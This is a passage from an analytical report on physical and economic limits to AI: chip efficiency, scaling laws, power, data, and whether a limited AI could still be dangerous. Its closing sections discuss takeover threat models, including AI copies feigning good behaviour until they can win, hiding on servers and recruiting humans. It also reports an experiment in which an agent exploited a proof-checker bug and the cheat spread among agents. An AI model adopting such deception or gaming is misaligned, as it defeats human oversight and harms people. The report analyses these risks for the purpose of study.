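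Q runs from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. Even the low end is well above the Landauer limit, because a transistor that held its state with only that limit's energy would flip by accident. N runs from 30 to 3,000. The low end is for a bare multiplying circuit with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any step. The high end allows for control circuits and other overheads. With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. Perfect transistors would therefore save only about half the energy unless the wires also improved.

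Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit speed, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This gave a maximum of 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

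The B300 is only about a third more efficient than the H100 at 16 bits, which leaves a factor of about 155 still to gain. At 4 bits, the remaining factor is about 420, because the assumption about precision implies a 16-fold gain over 16 bits, but the B300 runs only six times as fast. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would take about 21 years from 2023 to improve by the full factor of 207.

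The estimate covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory and logic apart, and lose the stored energy as heat whenever a transistor switches. It does not cover reversible circuits, computing inside the memory, or sending signals by light instead of electric wires. Energy is not yet the main expense. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. As chips get cheaper, electricity will make up a larger share of the price of computing, and a limit on efficiency would then stop that price from falling.

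Forethought estimates that energy efficiency can improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current chip paradigm, but it takes this figure from Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their result. For chips that approach the Landauer limit, Forethought divides a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule by about 10^13 today and gets a possible improvement of a little over six orders of magnitude. Nobody has designed such a chip, and Takahashi and Hayashi treat the Landauer limit as a conceptual yardstick far beyond current hardware. The reliability problem alone would reduce that gain by one or two orders of magnitude.

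At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Conventional chips could exceed that before reaching the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate. If the brain's abilities required 10^21 FLOP/s, its efficiency would be 5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, and even the best irreversible chip Forethought considers possible would be slightly less efficient.

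Forethought counts software separately because better software reduces the number of operations a task needs without changing the energy each one uses. It estimates the room for software improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude, its shakiest figure. It starts from 10^24 FLOP for everything a person learns in a lifetime and assumes that a future model will need 10^29 FLOP for a similar result, a difference of five orders. It then adds between four and twelve more for better data and for algorithms superior to the brain's. Ostrovsky puts recent leading training runs at around 10^26 FLOP. If a model trained on that scale reached human ability, the first part of the estimate would shrink from five orders to two. The second part is a judgement about how far the brain is from the best possible learner, which nobody knows. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note.

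### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that present semiconductor technology is a serious and perhaps insurmountable barrier to any AGI, and still more to a superintelligence. They calculate the power a superintelligence would need with what they call the Erasi equation:

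E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

Their inputs are:

- **E(brain):** 12 watts, the power of one human brain.
- **f:** 2.7 × 10^13, the number of times more energy that computers use than brains for the same work.
- **G:** 8 × 10^9, the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed.
- **s:** 3, the factor by which it must exceed them.

The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output and more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10^12 watts). If the machine has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the product is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times American capacity. An AGI that equalled one person would need a third of that.

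Stiefel and Coggan's result depends almost entirely on f, which they base on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so they multiply the power by 10,000 and get 2.7 gigawatts. They divide this by the brain's 12 watts, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation runs that much slower than real time. They make an arithmetic error, though it hardly matters at the scale of their result. Eight hours at 2.7 gigawatts is 7.8 × 10^13 joules for one simulated second. The brain uses 12 joules in that time, so f should be about 6.5 × 10^12, a quarter of their figure.

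A more important problem is that simulating a device in detail is a very inefficient way to do the device's job. The comparison gives an equally absurd result in reverse. A person who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers uses 1,200 joules of brain energy, while a B300 does a similar multiplication to three digits for about 5 × 10^-13 joules. By that test, the chip is 2 × 10^15 times as efficient as the brain.

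Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation and that clever programming can't reduce that amount. They say an emulation without precise biological detail might use a thousand times less energy, but that this would not be enough. They compare a car with an ox, which need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. But the car doesn't simulate the ox's muscles, so the comparison seems to support the objection.

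The Landauer limit also suggests that the brain does less computing than the simulation. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of thought. By Carlsmith's argument from that limit, 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second, about 60 times fewer. So unless the brain computes reversibly, most of the simulation's operations must reproduce the brain's chemistry and electricity without matching any step in its computation. Stiefel and Coggan could still be right that simple models of neurons leave out something essential, but that would not justify the whole of f.

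The published f also implies that one second of human thought would take 3.2 × 10^14 joules on a computer, so all the energy used to train Grok 4 would be enough for only about three and a half seconds of one person's thinking. Stiefel and Coggan deny that producing text shows human-like intelligence. Even so, the ability to answer questions on most school subjects is a lot to get from the energy equivalent of so little thought.

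The choice of G matters nearly as much. A preprint version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumed that 1 per cent of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing so, which gave a G of 8 million. The preprint also used an f ten times as large, and its result was a hundred times smaller than the published one. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts working on one problem, which suggests a G of about 50,000. The factor s is set at 3, based on the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. This ratio is a poor measure of ability, since three chimpanzees together can't do the algebra that one person can, but replacing 3 with 100 would raise the answer only 33-fold.

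The next table keeps s at 3 and varies the other two inputs. Its middle rows are based on Carlsmith's estimates and B300 chips, with the fourfold allowance for supporting equipment and for running below top speed.

| Basis for f | One person | 50,000 experts | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, 2.7 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 4.9 × 10^19 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, 9 × 10^7 | 3.2 GW | 1.6 × 10^14 W | 2.6 × 10^19 W |
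| 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, 9,000 | 320 kW | 16 GW | 2.6 × 10^15 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 90 | 3.2 kW | 160 MW | 2.6 × 10^13 W |
| As efficient as a brain, 1 | 36 W | 1.8 MW | 290 GW |

Stiefel and Coggan claim that any reasonable assumptions put the energy requirement orders of magnitude above the consumption of a large industrial nation. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a machine that outdid 50,000 experts would need 160 megawatts, and the largest AI data centres already exceed 100 megawatts, according to the IEA. Even if outdoing one person took 10^21 FLOP/s, it would need less than half the output of the largest American power station. Their claim does hold for a machine that has to outthink all of humanity at once, because on current chips that would take more power than the whole world uses today, even at the central estimate.

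They limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and say that superintelligence is not impossible in principle. They doubt that reversible computing could be fast enough, and they expect that an efficient machine would have to borrow from biology, perhaps by using large organic molecules that compute at several scales, as cells do. In their equation, a machine as efficient as the brain has an f of 1 and could surpass all eight billion people threefold on 290 gigawatts, about a quarter of American generating capacity.

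## Do diminishing returns put general intelligence out of reach?

The power an AGI would draw depends on how much computing it needs, and past training runs give some evidence about that. Each improvement in language models has tended to take far more computing than the one before. Some critics infer that the computing required will become unattainable before machines reach human level, and the usual formula for the trend does contain an infinity.

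### The cost of removing errors

A language model in training gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that does come, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/8 costs three bits, and a probability of 1 costs nothing. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits the average loss of efficiently planned training runs with a scaling law:

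L = L₀ + a × C^(−b).

C is the amount of computation used for training. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) equates it with the entropy of natural text, since even a perfect predictor cannot know whether a stranger's letter will begin "Dear Anna" or "Dear Tom". The other term is the reducible loss, the error that a better model could avoid. It equals a when C is 1, and the exponent b determines how fast it shrinks as C grows.

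To bring the reducible loss down to some level ε, a company needs

C = (a/ε)^(1/b).

The computing work required is finite for every ε above zero and goes to infinity only as ε goes to zero. Removing the last avoidable error would therefore take infinite computing work, but a company that can live with a few errors needs only a finite amount.

The computing work required is finite but can still be enormous. With b = 0.05, ten times the work removes only 11 per cent of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the work, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^20 times. A 10^20-fold increase over Grok 4's training run would be 5 × 10^46 operations. Even at the best efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional chips, this would use about 17 times as much energy as life on Earth has used in four billion years. If b were 0.05 and AGI required cutting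 today's reducible loss to a tenth, the critics would be right that this way of building it is hopeless.

The exponent of 0.05 may be too low for the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put the exponent at about 0.054, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds roughly 0.05 in nearly all studies that fit the loss without an L₀ term. Those fits track the total loss, including the floor L₀, which cannot fall. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the results of six models and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. That test varied model size instead of computing work, C. If the same correction applies to C, b is nearer 0.1, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times the work instead of a million times.

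Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that even a factor of 1,000 is too much. They accept that language models keep improving with size and face no formal limit, but they call the regime unsustainable. They also deny that the floor makes it sustainable. If the floor is 1 per cent of the smallest model's loss and the rest shrinks with a relatively large exponent of 1/3, the floor exceeds the rest once the resource N, such as the amount of data, passes about a million. Beyond that point, the total loss hardly falls.

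The arithmetic is right, but a total loss that hardly falls may mean that little avoidable error is left. If the unavoidable loss is 1 and the avoidable loss is 0.1, eight times the resources will halve the avoidable part, while the total drops only from 1.1 to 1.05. Succi and colleagues would answer that a sound numerical method approaches the exact answer as its resources grow. That is a fair demand on a program that solves an equation with an exact solution, but a letter can continue in many sensible ways, so even the best model can't always predict the next word.

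They also give a reason to expect small exponents. Suppose the data are points in a space of d dimensions, and the learner divides that space into N cells, each N^(−1/d) wide. If it fits a straight slope inside each cell, its squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width, so it falls as N^(−4/d). For d = 100, which is about what they assume for language models, the exponent is 0.04, and halving the error takes 34 million times the resources. Rough, irregular data make the exponent even smaller. However, they introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the exponent could be larger, and it doesn't follow that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, as they conclude.

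### Can engineers change the curve?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of today's networks determine the exponents, almost regardless of the data. They expect near-term gains to come from the coefficients, such as *a*. *Fast and Simplex* likewise cites studies in which most new techniques do not change the exponent.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tests a recipe in which the model grows during training. The exponent improved, and a run with eight times the computation of the largest run used in the fit matched the predicted curve. However, that run's model had 7.4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a factor of eight is a small extrapolation when the argument is about factors of a million.

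Because the curve is so flat, lowering the loss through computing work alone takes a great deal of it, so even small improvements in method can save a lot. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reviews one study that raised the exponent b from 0.051 to 0.056 by setting a network's starting weights differently. That change cuts the computing work needed to halve the loss by a factor of more than three. With b at 0.05, lowering a by 10 per cent reduces the loss as much as an eightfold increase in computing work would.

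### From guessing words to doing tasks

AGI requires ability at tasks, and skill at predicting the next token is an imperfect measure of that ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at next-token prediction than even quite small language models. So human-level ability and a low loss on text can each occur without the other.

Loss and ability are connected. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of data have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. But the relationship varies greatly between tasks, and sometimes a lower loss comes with worse performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, got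 worse, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues think better measurement methods might remove some of these difficulties. For now, nobody can predict from a loss curve how much computing a given ability will take.

Companies also improve a model after its main training run, for instance by training it to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can raise task performance substantially without adding to the computation that scaling laws usually count. Changing the software around a model can also improve its results. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes a small model that solved essentially none of the problems in a standard programming test. It kept misspelling function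 names, so he added a search for the nearest real name, and the success rate rose to 7 per cent. Closing tags that the model had left open raised it to 14 per cent, and further changes raised it to 24 per cent, about level with GPT-4o at the time.

Long tasks add another complication. If a task has H steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task half the time when p^H = 1/2, or

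H = ln 2 / (−ln p).

H is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that small gains in accuracy, which look like a plateau on single-step tests, can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. The formula assumes a constant error rate and no corrections, and the paper's own experiments show that neither assumption quite holds.

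The scaling law could still be a serious obstacle. Near perfect accuracy, doubling H means halving the error rate per step. If that error rate fell with the same exponent of 0.05, each doubling would again take a million times the computing work. The argument helps only if errors on tasks fall faster than errors on text, and we need measured results to show whether they do.

### Dettmers's case from hardware

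Dettmers's December 2025 argument begins with how data moves inside a chip. A chip keeps data in several caches built with the same technology. The cache nearest the calculating circuits is small and fast, and the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel further. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but improve data movement less. Most of a chip's area already goes to memory, and he says a chip that performed 10^19 operations per second would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He regards the transformer as close to the best physically possible way of combining nearby and distant information.

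He then argues that chips have almost stopped improving. He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and the later gains came from one-off features such as faster memory and shorter numbers. Designers have cut numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and they can't halve them many more times. He expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

His third premise is that linear progress needs exponentially more resources, because new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones and physical resources interfere with each other as they accumulate. While chips were improving exponentially, they provided those resources at a roughly linear cost. Without that improvement, the cost becomes exponential, which he thinks leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

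Dettmers also defines AGI more strictly than most authors do, requiring it to do everything people do, including physical work. He argues that robots learn under similar scaling laws, but that data from the physical world cost far more to collect than text. A machine could therefore meet the definition used in this report without meeting his.

It is plausible that steady progress requires exponentially more resources, but that alone doesn't put general intelligence out of reach. If each equal step of progress doubles the cost, ten more steps would raise it to about 1,000 times today's level, and forty would raise it to about a trillion times. Companies might pay for ten steps, and Dettmers doesn't estimate how many separate current systems from AGI, so his rule gives no reason to think the number is closer to forty. He also says that human brains have hit an energy limit because a pregnant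 woman could not feed a larger one, but that limit doesn't apply to data centres.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days. He is also vice-president of kernels (the low-level programs that run on graphics chips) at Together AI. The company sells computing for AI models, so it gains if better software can still get much more out of existing chips. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his post, says that leading training runs often reach only about 20 per cent of their chips' top speed, and that chips answering queries often reach less than 10 per cent. Fu adds that companies could train models with 4-bit numbers, and that today's models show little of what the newest hardware can do because companies trained them on older chips.

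On his figures, raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent, which nobody could fully achieve, would multiply useful computing by five. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on a B300 would multiply it by about three again. Together that is a factor of 15, or roughly two years of growth at the recent pace. Some companies have less to gain, since estimates implied that the chips used for Grok 4 already ran at 57 per cent utilisation. Fu has shown that the limit, if there is one, is somewhat further off than Dettmers thought, but gains like these also run out.

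The two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling* and agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both find AI agents useful for serious work. Dettmers has written that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text, but he denies that this leads to AGI.

The longer record of chip progress counts against his view. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, though an average over so long a period could hide a recent slowdown. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs to the end of 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

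### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of using a model that reaches a given benchmark score has dropped quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that this price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while Emberson and Roodman (2026), in work for Epoch AI, found an average factor of 13. If the price kept falling fivefold each year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $8 in three years. At a thirteenfold yearly fall, it would cost less than 50 cents.

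Part of this decline comes from price competition, and developers may tune cheap models to well-known tests. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a more cautious estimate, that the underlying cost of computing falls at least fourfold a year. Even at that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Meanwhile, the cost of being first to reach a new ability has risen. The computing work in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Computing has therefore grown by a factor of about a million, so companies have already paid for one halving of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.05. The falling price of existing abilities helps with AGI only to the extent that the same improvements in method also work at the frontier. They partly do, because a company can put the savings into a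 larger run.

### What finite systems reached in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Forecasters at AI Futures cited METR's new version of the measure as one reason for expecting AI to replace human programmers sooner than they had before. One of them moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

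Task lengths could not have grown this fast if errors on tasks had fallen only as fast as a scaling law with b = 0.05 predicts. Each doubling in task length would have needed a million times as much computation, while the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Better training methods and better software around the models must account for much of the growth. But the measure relies heavily on software tasks, and progress elsewhere may be slower.

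ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the spot. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard software. With software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, it scored 99.9 per cent. The lower figure is fairer for comparing models. The gap shows how much performance depends on a machine's memory and notes, which were also important in the proofs by Cui and colleagues.

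FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra reached 97.6 per cent. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut this tier from 50 to 43. The problems also have answers that a grader can check, unlike much intellectual work.

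Newer results go beyond fixed tests. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They treat such results as possible today only at high cost. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

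People disagree about whether any of these systems is an AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is one. In September, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran an article titled *AGI has arrived*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed. High scores in mathematics and programming don't establish that a system is an AGI, because the definition covers most of what a typical person can do with their mind.

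Reliability is one reason for doubt. If errors occur at a constant rate, a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time can do only 14-minute tasks with 99 per cent reliability. Many jobs need that higher reliability. Robots lag further behind, for the reasons Dettmers gives, which matters if AGI includes physical work.

### Power, chips, data and money

Nobody knows whether AGI needs more computing, or how much more. Suppose it needs a million times the effective computing of today's largest training runs. Effective computing counts gains from better algorithms as if they came from extra chips. The table uses the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade or longer.

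| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 11 times | 6 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 9 |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 13 |
| Chips only | 1.5 times | 34 |

None of these rates can last forever, and the one in the top row will probably end first. At 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion now would spend nearly $100 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten. Investors would need to see enormous revenue long before then.

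The supply of power and chips limits how fast even a rich company can build. A million times Grok 4's 310 GWh is about ten years of the world's electricity. Conventional chips at their estimated maximum efficiency could do the same computation with about 5 per cent of one year's supply, but those chips are decades away at the recent rate of improvement. The IEA also reports equipment shortages, which add to the delay.

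Training data may run short sooner. In the fits that *Fast and Simplex* cites, the optimal amount of training text grows roughly as the square root of the computation, so a million times the computation calls for 1,000 times the text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A thousand times that is 15 quadrillion, about 50 times the stock of usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI in 2024. Companies therefore have to find other material, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could learn from data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but is harder in medicine or management, where checking takes months and involves people.

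Any of these shortages could delay AGI for years, and several at once could delay it for decades. If growth stopped for good below the level AGI requires, this route would never lead to AGI. The obstacle would then be the resources that one training method needs, and a more efficient method would remove it. Children learn on 20 watts from far less text than Llama 3 did, so learning with less energy and text is physically possible, although nobody can say how long it will take to find a way to do it on chips.

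## Can an AI within these limits still pose a catastrophic risk?

Physical limits rule out a threat model only if it requires an ability beyond those limits. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about how far above human ability any such limit is likely to be.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy on the limits of intelligence

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He also granted that the physical limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than those on a brain. He was more concerned with limits that emerge from complexity, such as Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, which suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships.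 Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh saw no reason to think people are close to it, but little reason to think it is far above them.

His example also shows how groups get round a limit on individuals. Nobody can know 100,000 colleagues, but companies of that size exist because they rely on contracts, written rules and layers of management. Even if no single machine could be much cleverer than a person, an organisation of machines might outdo any organisation of people.

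Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh point by point. He accepts the physical limits of Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd, and adds that some tasks have their own ceilings. Programmers solved draughts in 2007, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. But he thinks the limits on intelligence may be too far away to matter in practice. He later wrote that they matter for a threat model only if they lie below human ability. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change over time, but this is speculation, and his argument doesn't need it.

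They also disagree about what happens if each improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose a system starts with a score of 100 and gains 50 points in the first round of self-improvement, then half as much in each later round. Its score approaches

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200,

and never exceeds it. This is Walsh's case. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. If the gains are 50, 50/2, 50/3 and so on, the score passes 200 in the fourth round. However, it takes about 37 million rounds to reach 1,000, so growth without limit can also be extremely slow.

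Nobody knows whether AI research follows either pattern. But if the starting score of 100 is the human level, even Walsh's system ends up well above it. So although his argument is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, it is only a weak reason to think we are safe.

### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if groups of systems count. But they list fundamental limits that go well beyond the physics of computing. Experiments on living things and economies must run in real time because nobody can simulate these systems accurately enough. Moving matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are logically possible but impossible to build with finite resources. They also list the limits of measurement, complexity and logic described earlier.

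Chess shows why such a list doesn't settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Perfect play would require a search that no computer could finish, so a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, but ordinary chess programs still beat every human champion. To rule out a feat, one would have to prove that even a good approximation would take too much computation, and theorists have few such proofs.

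An AI within these limits can still be a threat. No program can find every flaw in arbitrary software, but this limit hinders attackers less than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender would like to close them all.

### Advantages that need no greater intelligence

Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't make a system more intelligent, and adapts an example from the writer Vernor Vinge: a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn, but admits that nobody can test this. The example matters less if the system starts at the human level. A programmer who worked ten times as fast would do ten years of programming in one year, unless something else caused delays.

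Genewein and colleagues list several other advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power:

- **Copying.** It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a person. A model that occupies two terabytes can cross a connection of ten gigabits per second in 27 minutes, and the copy has everything the original had learned.
- **Shared experience.** Copies of a neural network can pool the adjustments that each makes while learning. If 1,000 copies each worked for a day and pooled everything, every one of them would have nearly three years of experience by the evening.
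- **Memory.** Current models can take in several books within seconds, and larger machines can keep more text available at once.
- **Movement between machines.** An operator can stop a system, move it to better hardware and start it again where it left off.

Pooling experience is the least certain of these. Copying already works for any program, but most current models stop learning once their developers release them, and learning continuously from work remains an open problem. A record of what one agent did may also leave out what another would need to know to act well.

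### How many copies could run on one gigawatt?

One gigawatt is the output of a large power station. Nobody has measured the power needed by a system that everyone accepts as an AGI, so the first column of this table contains assumptions. The last column compares copies that run all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40.

| Assumed power per copy | Copies on one gigawatt | People needed for the same hours |
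|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 1 million | 4.2 million |
| 10 kW | 100,000 | 420,000 |
| 100 kW | 10,000 | 42,000 |

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power suggest that this range is reasonable. With the same fourfold allowance as before, B300 chips would need about 1.1 kilowatts to match his central estimate and about 110 kilowatts to match the top of his plausible range. If matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, a single copy would use the whole gigawatt, and no threat that depends on running many copies would be practical with present chips.

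Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* bases its estimate on text output instead of comparisons with the brain. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models in 2025 and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that measure GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

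If each H100 uses 1.7 kilowatts, including its supporting equipment and cooling, that fleet draws about 0.8 gigawatts. The central estimate then works out to roughly 120 watts per worker, and the low end of the interval to 2 kilowatts per worker. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives 650 watts. These figures are low, but they cover only tasks that AI can already do. A system able to do everything a person can might use much more power.

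Even the last row of the table describes a large workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. The operator could also run fewer, faster copies. Running a copy ten times as fast would take roughly ten times the power, so the power needed for 100,000 copies at normal speed could instead run about 10,000 fast ones.

The number of copies could also grow. Genewein and colleagues assume a threefold gain from better software each year. At that rate, the same gigawatt could run 243 times as many copies after five years, even if no copy became more intelligent.

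### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity. He leaves aside why they might try. He assumes that they have human-like skills in research and planning and that they coordinate with each other.

He gets the size of their population from the hardware that trained them:

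copies that can run for a year = (operations used in training) / (operations one copy uses in a year).

Karnofsky assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the compute used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

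On B300 chips, 300 million copies of this kind would draw about 34 gigawatts, around 3 per cent of American generating capacity. No law of physics rules this out. But the estimated number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, it falls to 30 million. If a training run as small as Grok 4's had also been enough to produce AGI, the same calculation would give about 16,000.

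The high cost of training AGI is therefore only partly reassuring. A higher training cost makes it less likely that anyone will succeed, but it also means that whoever does will own enough hardware to run more copies. The number of copies stays small only if each one is expensive to run.

A common objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the systems could behave well until they had a realistic chance of winning, recruit people to rent servers for them, and hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. Another objection is that software has no body. Yampolskiy answers that a system with internet access can hire people, pay in digital currency and order synthetic DNA. Both replies are plausible because dishonest people already do these things, but doing all of them for years without being caught would be much harder than succeeding once.

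The argument's weakest part is probably its assumption that the systems would act together. Different companies and governments would own them, and some would be watching for misbehaviour by others. Karnofsky grants that this could preserve a balance of power among people, but thinks it wouldn't help if the AI systems sided with each other.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that gives a little evidence on both sides. A group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents reported the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats, so the trick continued to work. The experiment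 suggests that bad behaviour can spread among agents without any plan, and that a large group of agents needn't be united.

Outside simulations, AI agents caused real security incidents in 2026, with abilities and hardware far below any physical limit.

### What thinking alone can't speed up

Human-level intelligence has already been enough to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce the first atomic bombs and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. This supports Karnofsky's claim that numbers and organisation can substitute for superhuman ability. But most of those people built or operated factories, which supports his critics, since a hundred thousand extra physicists without factories could have done more calculations but not built a bomb.

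Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of a project, and machines do that part s times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If thinking is 99 per cent of the work and machines do it 100 times as fast, the project finishes about 50 times as fast. If thinking is half the work, the same machines make the project slightly less than twice as fast. Breaking into computers is close to the first case, while developing a weapon that needs new materials, tests and a production line is closer to the second, or speeds up even less.

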